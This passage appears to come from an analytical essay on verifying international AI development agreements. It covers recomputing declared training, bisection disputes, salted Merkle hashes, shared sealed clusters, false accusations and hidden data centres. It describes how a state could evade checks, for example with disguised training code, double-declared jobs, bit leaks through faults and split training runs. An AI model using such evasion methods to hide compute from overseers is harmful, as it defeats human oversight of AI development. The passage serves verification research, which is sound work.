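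The protocol also needs two parties that can run the same computation. Here only the declaring state has the weights, the training data and the users' prompts, and it won't hand them to its rival. Without them, the checking state can't produce its own trace to compare.

Nor do the parties start from a program that a client chose. The declaring state writes the program, which may not do what its name suggests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe "training" code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them over the model. Anyone who recomputed a step would get exactly the declared result. They suggest requiring every update to have the form

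$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i),$$

where $W_i$ are the weights, the $g$ are gradients that the checking state can compute with its own code, and $u$ is a simple function, for example one that fits into 10,000 characters of Python. They would also have the training data arrive in a verifiably random order, which defeats attacks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. But random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes.

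No court has authority over two rival states, so neither has to accept a referee, and even a very large bond would be small compared with a military advantage. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on the cheater's wish to stay hidden. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm to the cheater of getting caught, exceeds the gain. For rival laboratories in one country, a regulator could act as referee and hold their deposits, though they would still want to keep their weights secret from each other.

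### What a dispute reveals

During the search the parties send only hashes, which reveal little if the parties salt them by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing. Without a salt, an outsider can test guesses. If each leaf of a Merkle tree holds one 16-bit weight, a laptop can hash all 65,536 possible values in a fraction of a second. A membership proof includes the hash of the neighbouring leaf, so it would reveal that weight too. Each leaf therefore needs its own salt, and both parties must use the same salts or their hashes will differ even where their data agree. The length of the search still shows roughly how many steps the computation had.

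The last step reveals much more. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for open models, whose weights are already public. Each leaf of TAO's weight tree is a whole tensor, so opening one shows the challenger a complete weight matrix. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns takes 134 megabytes in FP16, about a thousandth of a model with 70 billion parameters, so an opponent could collect the whole model in roughly a thousand disputes.

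Showing only the operator's input and output would not protect the matrix for long. The output is the input multiplied by the matrix, and each token supplies one row of input. An opponent who sees 8,192 linearly independent rows and their outputs can solve for the matrix, apart from rounding errors. Nine texts of 1,000 tokens might be enough.

The parties could keep splitting the operator, as in the earlier matrix example, until the referee sees only one weight, one input number and a running total. For a product of two matrices of this size, that takes 39 halvings. Alternatively, they could stop at the operator, and the declaring state could give a validity proof that hides the matrix. Proofs are slow to generate, but this one would cover only a single operator. If a GPU computes the product in a hundredth of a second, a proof that takes a million times as long would take under three hours.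 The remaining difficulty is the GPU's rounding, as with other validity proofs.

Both remedies protect the weights from the referee but not from the opposing party, which needs them to run the computation and take part in the search. Proving only the last step therefore leaves the larger part of the problem unsolved.

### A shared room for the second run

Proposals for AI agreements deal with this by putting the second run in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, where the checking state's machines can read the weights but can't send them out. The checking state supplies, guards and operates the chips, and the declaring state controls everything that leaves by blocking cables and radio signals and searching the staff on their way out. The cluster might report only whether a declaration passed.

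Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that runs privacy-preserving computations, and they consider a neutral site as one option. Neither side would control the building at a neutral site, but the declaring state would have to send its secrets abroad and trust the host. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* does not allow this, because its design never lets confidential data leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. If the checking state instead keeps its machines in a room at the declaring state's own data centre, it has to worry about tampering.

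Neither place solves the problem of trusting the chips. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore has each side bring its own machines. The machines process the same records and compare their answers. A machine that reruns a computation is not given the declared result, so it can't simply copy it. Optical splitters copy whatever the checking state's equipment sends out, so the declaring state can inspect it.

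Alternatively, the chips could report what they ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding hardware to AI chips to act as a trusted third party between states. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state.

### What the proposals would recompute

Baker and colleagues trace the idea of recomputing declared AI work to a 2021 method by Jia and co-authors and to Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking training runs. Their version and the later ones differ mainly in who does the recomputing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives the shortest description.

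| Proposal | What it would recompute | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | random segments of training, with values that the chips had logged | a trusted cluster |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | training between random neighbouring checkpoints, and answers to random prompts | chips that the checking state supplies and the declaring state seals off |
| MIRI, 2026 | a fraction of the logged chip activity | hardware that both sides trust |
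| *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* | random samples of a data centre's recorded traffic | both sides' machines, in a sealed room on the declaring state's site |

They compare a declared result with a recomputed one, and a mismatch starts an investigation. None of them appears to search interactively for the step where the two computations diverge.

Sampling may be enough when an agreement needs to detect only large violations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would detect misreporting of 0.1% of all records with 96% probability, however many records there are. If each record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records at a site with 200,000 GPUs represents the work of 200 GPUs. Bisection would find even a single altered record, but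 only after a complete second run.

Validity proofs would avoid the shared room. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes 803 GPU-seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof passed, the checking state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. With proofs as fast as Solberg's for whole-number models, the same GPUs could check almost nine times as many requests a day.

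Trials have begun, but there seem to be no published results. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. The pilot records network traffic and recomputes with DiFR, the statistical check by Karvonen and colleagues. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and will publish its failures as well as its successes. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined tested confidential safety evaluations, not recomputation.

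Harack and colleagues judge that rules about data-centre computations are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort.

### Where a search could help

Bisection could still settle one kind of dispute in these designs, although none of the proposals suggests it. In the shared room, both sides' machines have the same record and run the same program. If they return different answers, neither state has a reason to trust the other's machine. The two-party protocol was designed for this situation, in which both machines hold the data and at least one is honest unless both states are lying.

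The machines could compare hashes until they narrow the dispute to a single multiplication and addition. A referee still has to carry out that step, but a smaller step requires less trust in the referee. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A chip that only hashes, multiplies and adds may be simple enough, unlike one that runs a language model.

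A search would also help if the states trust only ordinary processors. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using one. If the time grows in the same proportion, imitating a week of one chip's work would take about 190 years, while imitating an operator that takes the chip a hundredth of a second would take under two minutes.

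### Accusing a rival falsely

The checking state could deliberately have its machine report a false mismatch. In an ordinary two-party dispute that ends with an open operator, the state would lose but keep a 134-megabyte matrix, about a billion bits. With no deposit at stake, it could do this repeatedly.

The shared room reveals far less. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that a deliberately triggered fault can leak one bit, and suggests agreeing on a limit beyond which faults count as suspicious. Copying the matrix one bit at a time would take a billion accusations. But a single bit can still be valuable if, for example, the machine reports a fault only when a prompt mentions a certain weapon.

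Adding a search to the room would create a new leak if outsiders learned where the search ended. In the earlier example of a long training run, the search could end at any of about $2^{66}$ points, so a machine that gave false answers could send up to 66 bits by choosing one of them. The opened weight would add another 16 bits. The room should therefore disclose only which machine was wrong.

With that restriction, an accused state could clear itself without showing any data to its rival. Without a search, it can only set its own machine's result against its rival's, and the accuser can use the uncertainty to demand more access. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous findings, including requests for clarification, closer investigation, more intrusive inspection and, in extreme cases, a pause in the accused state's computing. An accuser might welcome intrusive inspection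 as a way to learn secrets, or a pause as a way to slow its rival down.

Even without a pause, checking can take a long time because the trusted cluster is small. Suppose a training run took 90 days on 10,000 chips and the declaring state saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. Rerunning the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints on 100 similar chips would take another 90 days. With 1,000 checkpoints, it would take nine days. If the state could not deploy the model in the meantime, a false accusation would gain the accuser that much time. A pause would be more expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 200,000 GPUs costs $9.6 million a day.

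An agreement could let work continue during a dispute and suspend a state's right to accuse after its machines had lost several disputes. It would have to tolerate some losses, because a chip fault can make an honest state lose. Letting work continue would help a real violator, who could finish training before a dispute over an early step was resolved. The states would have to decide whether they fear this more than false accusations that halt work.

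### Work that nobody declared

Recomputation and bisection can check only computations that a state has declared and committed to. A state could run a permitted model correctly in one building and train a forbidden one in another, and the declared work would still pass every check.

Network monitoring makes this harder within known data centres. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every line between the data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic, and the checking state could later demand the data behind any hash. Software on the device would also remove hidden signals in the timing and addressing of messages. A secret run could still happen, but its results would be hard to send out without leaving a record. Their design does not cover recomputing the traffic, and they have not yet built the device.

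Baker and colleagues also suggest estimating the chips' total work, for example from their power consumption, and comparing it with the declared work. The estimate is difficult because the share of a chip's capacity in use ranges from under 1% to about 90%. At a site with 200,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 20,000 chips. A state could also cover undeclared work by running a job once and declaring it twice, and recomputing the job would confirm both declarations.

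Hidden data centres are harder still. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls them a very important problem but leaves them out, after a reader objected that a government could build them together with its own companies. A state might not need a large one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that it could split a big training run across several smaller, innocent-looking sites. Finding those depends on tracking chips from the factory, on intelligence services and on whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know about a project, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report listed 287 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that the number could fall if AI systems take over more of the engineering, though some people might still be needed.
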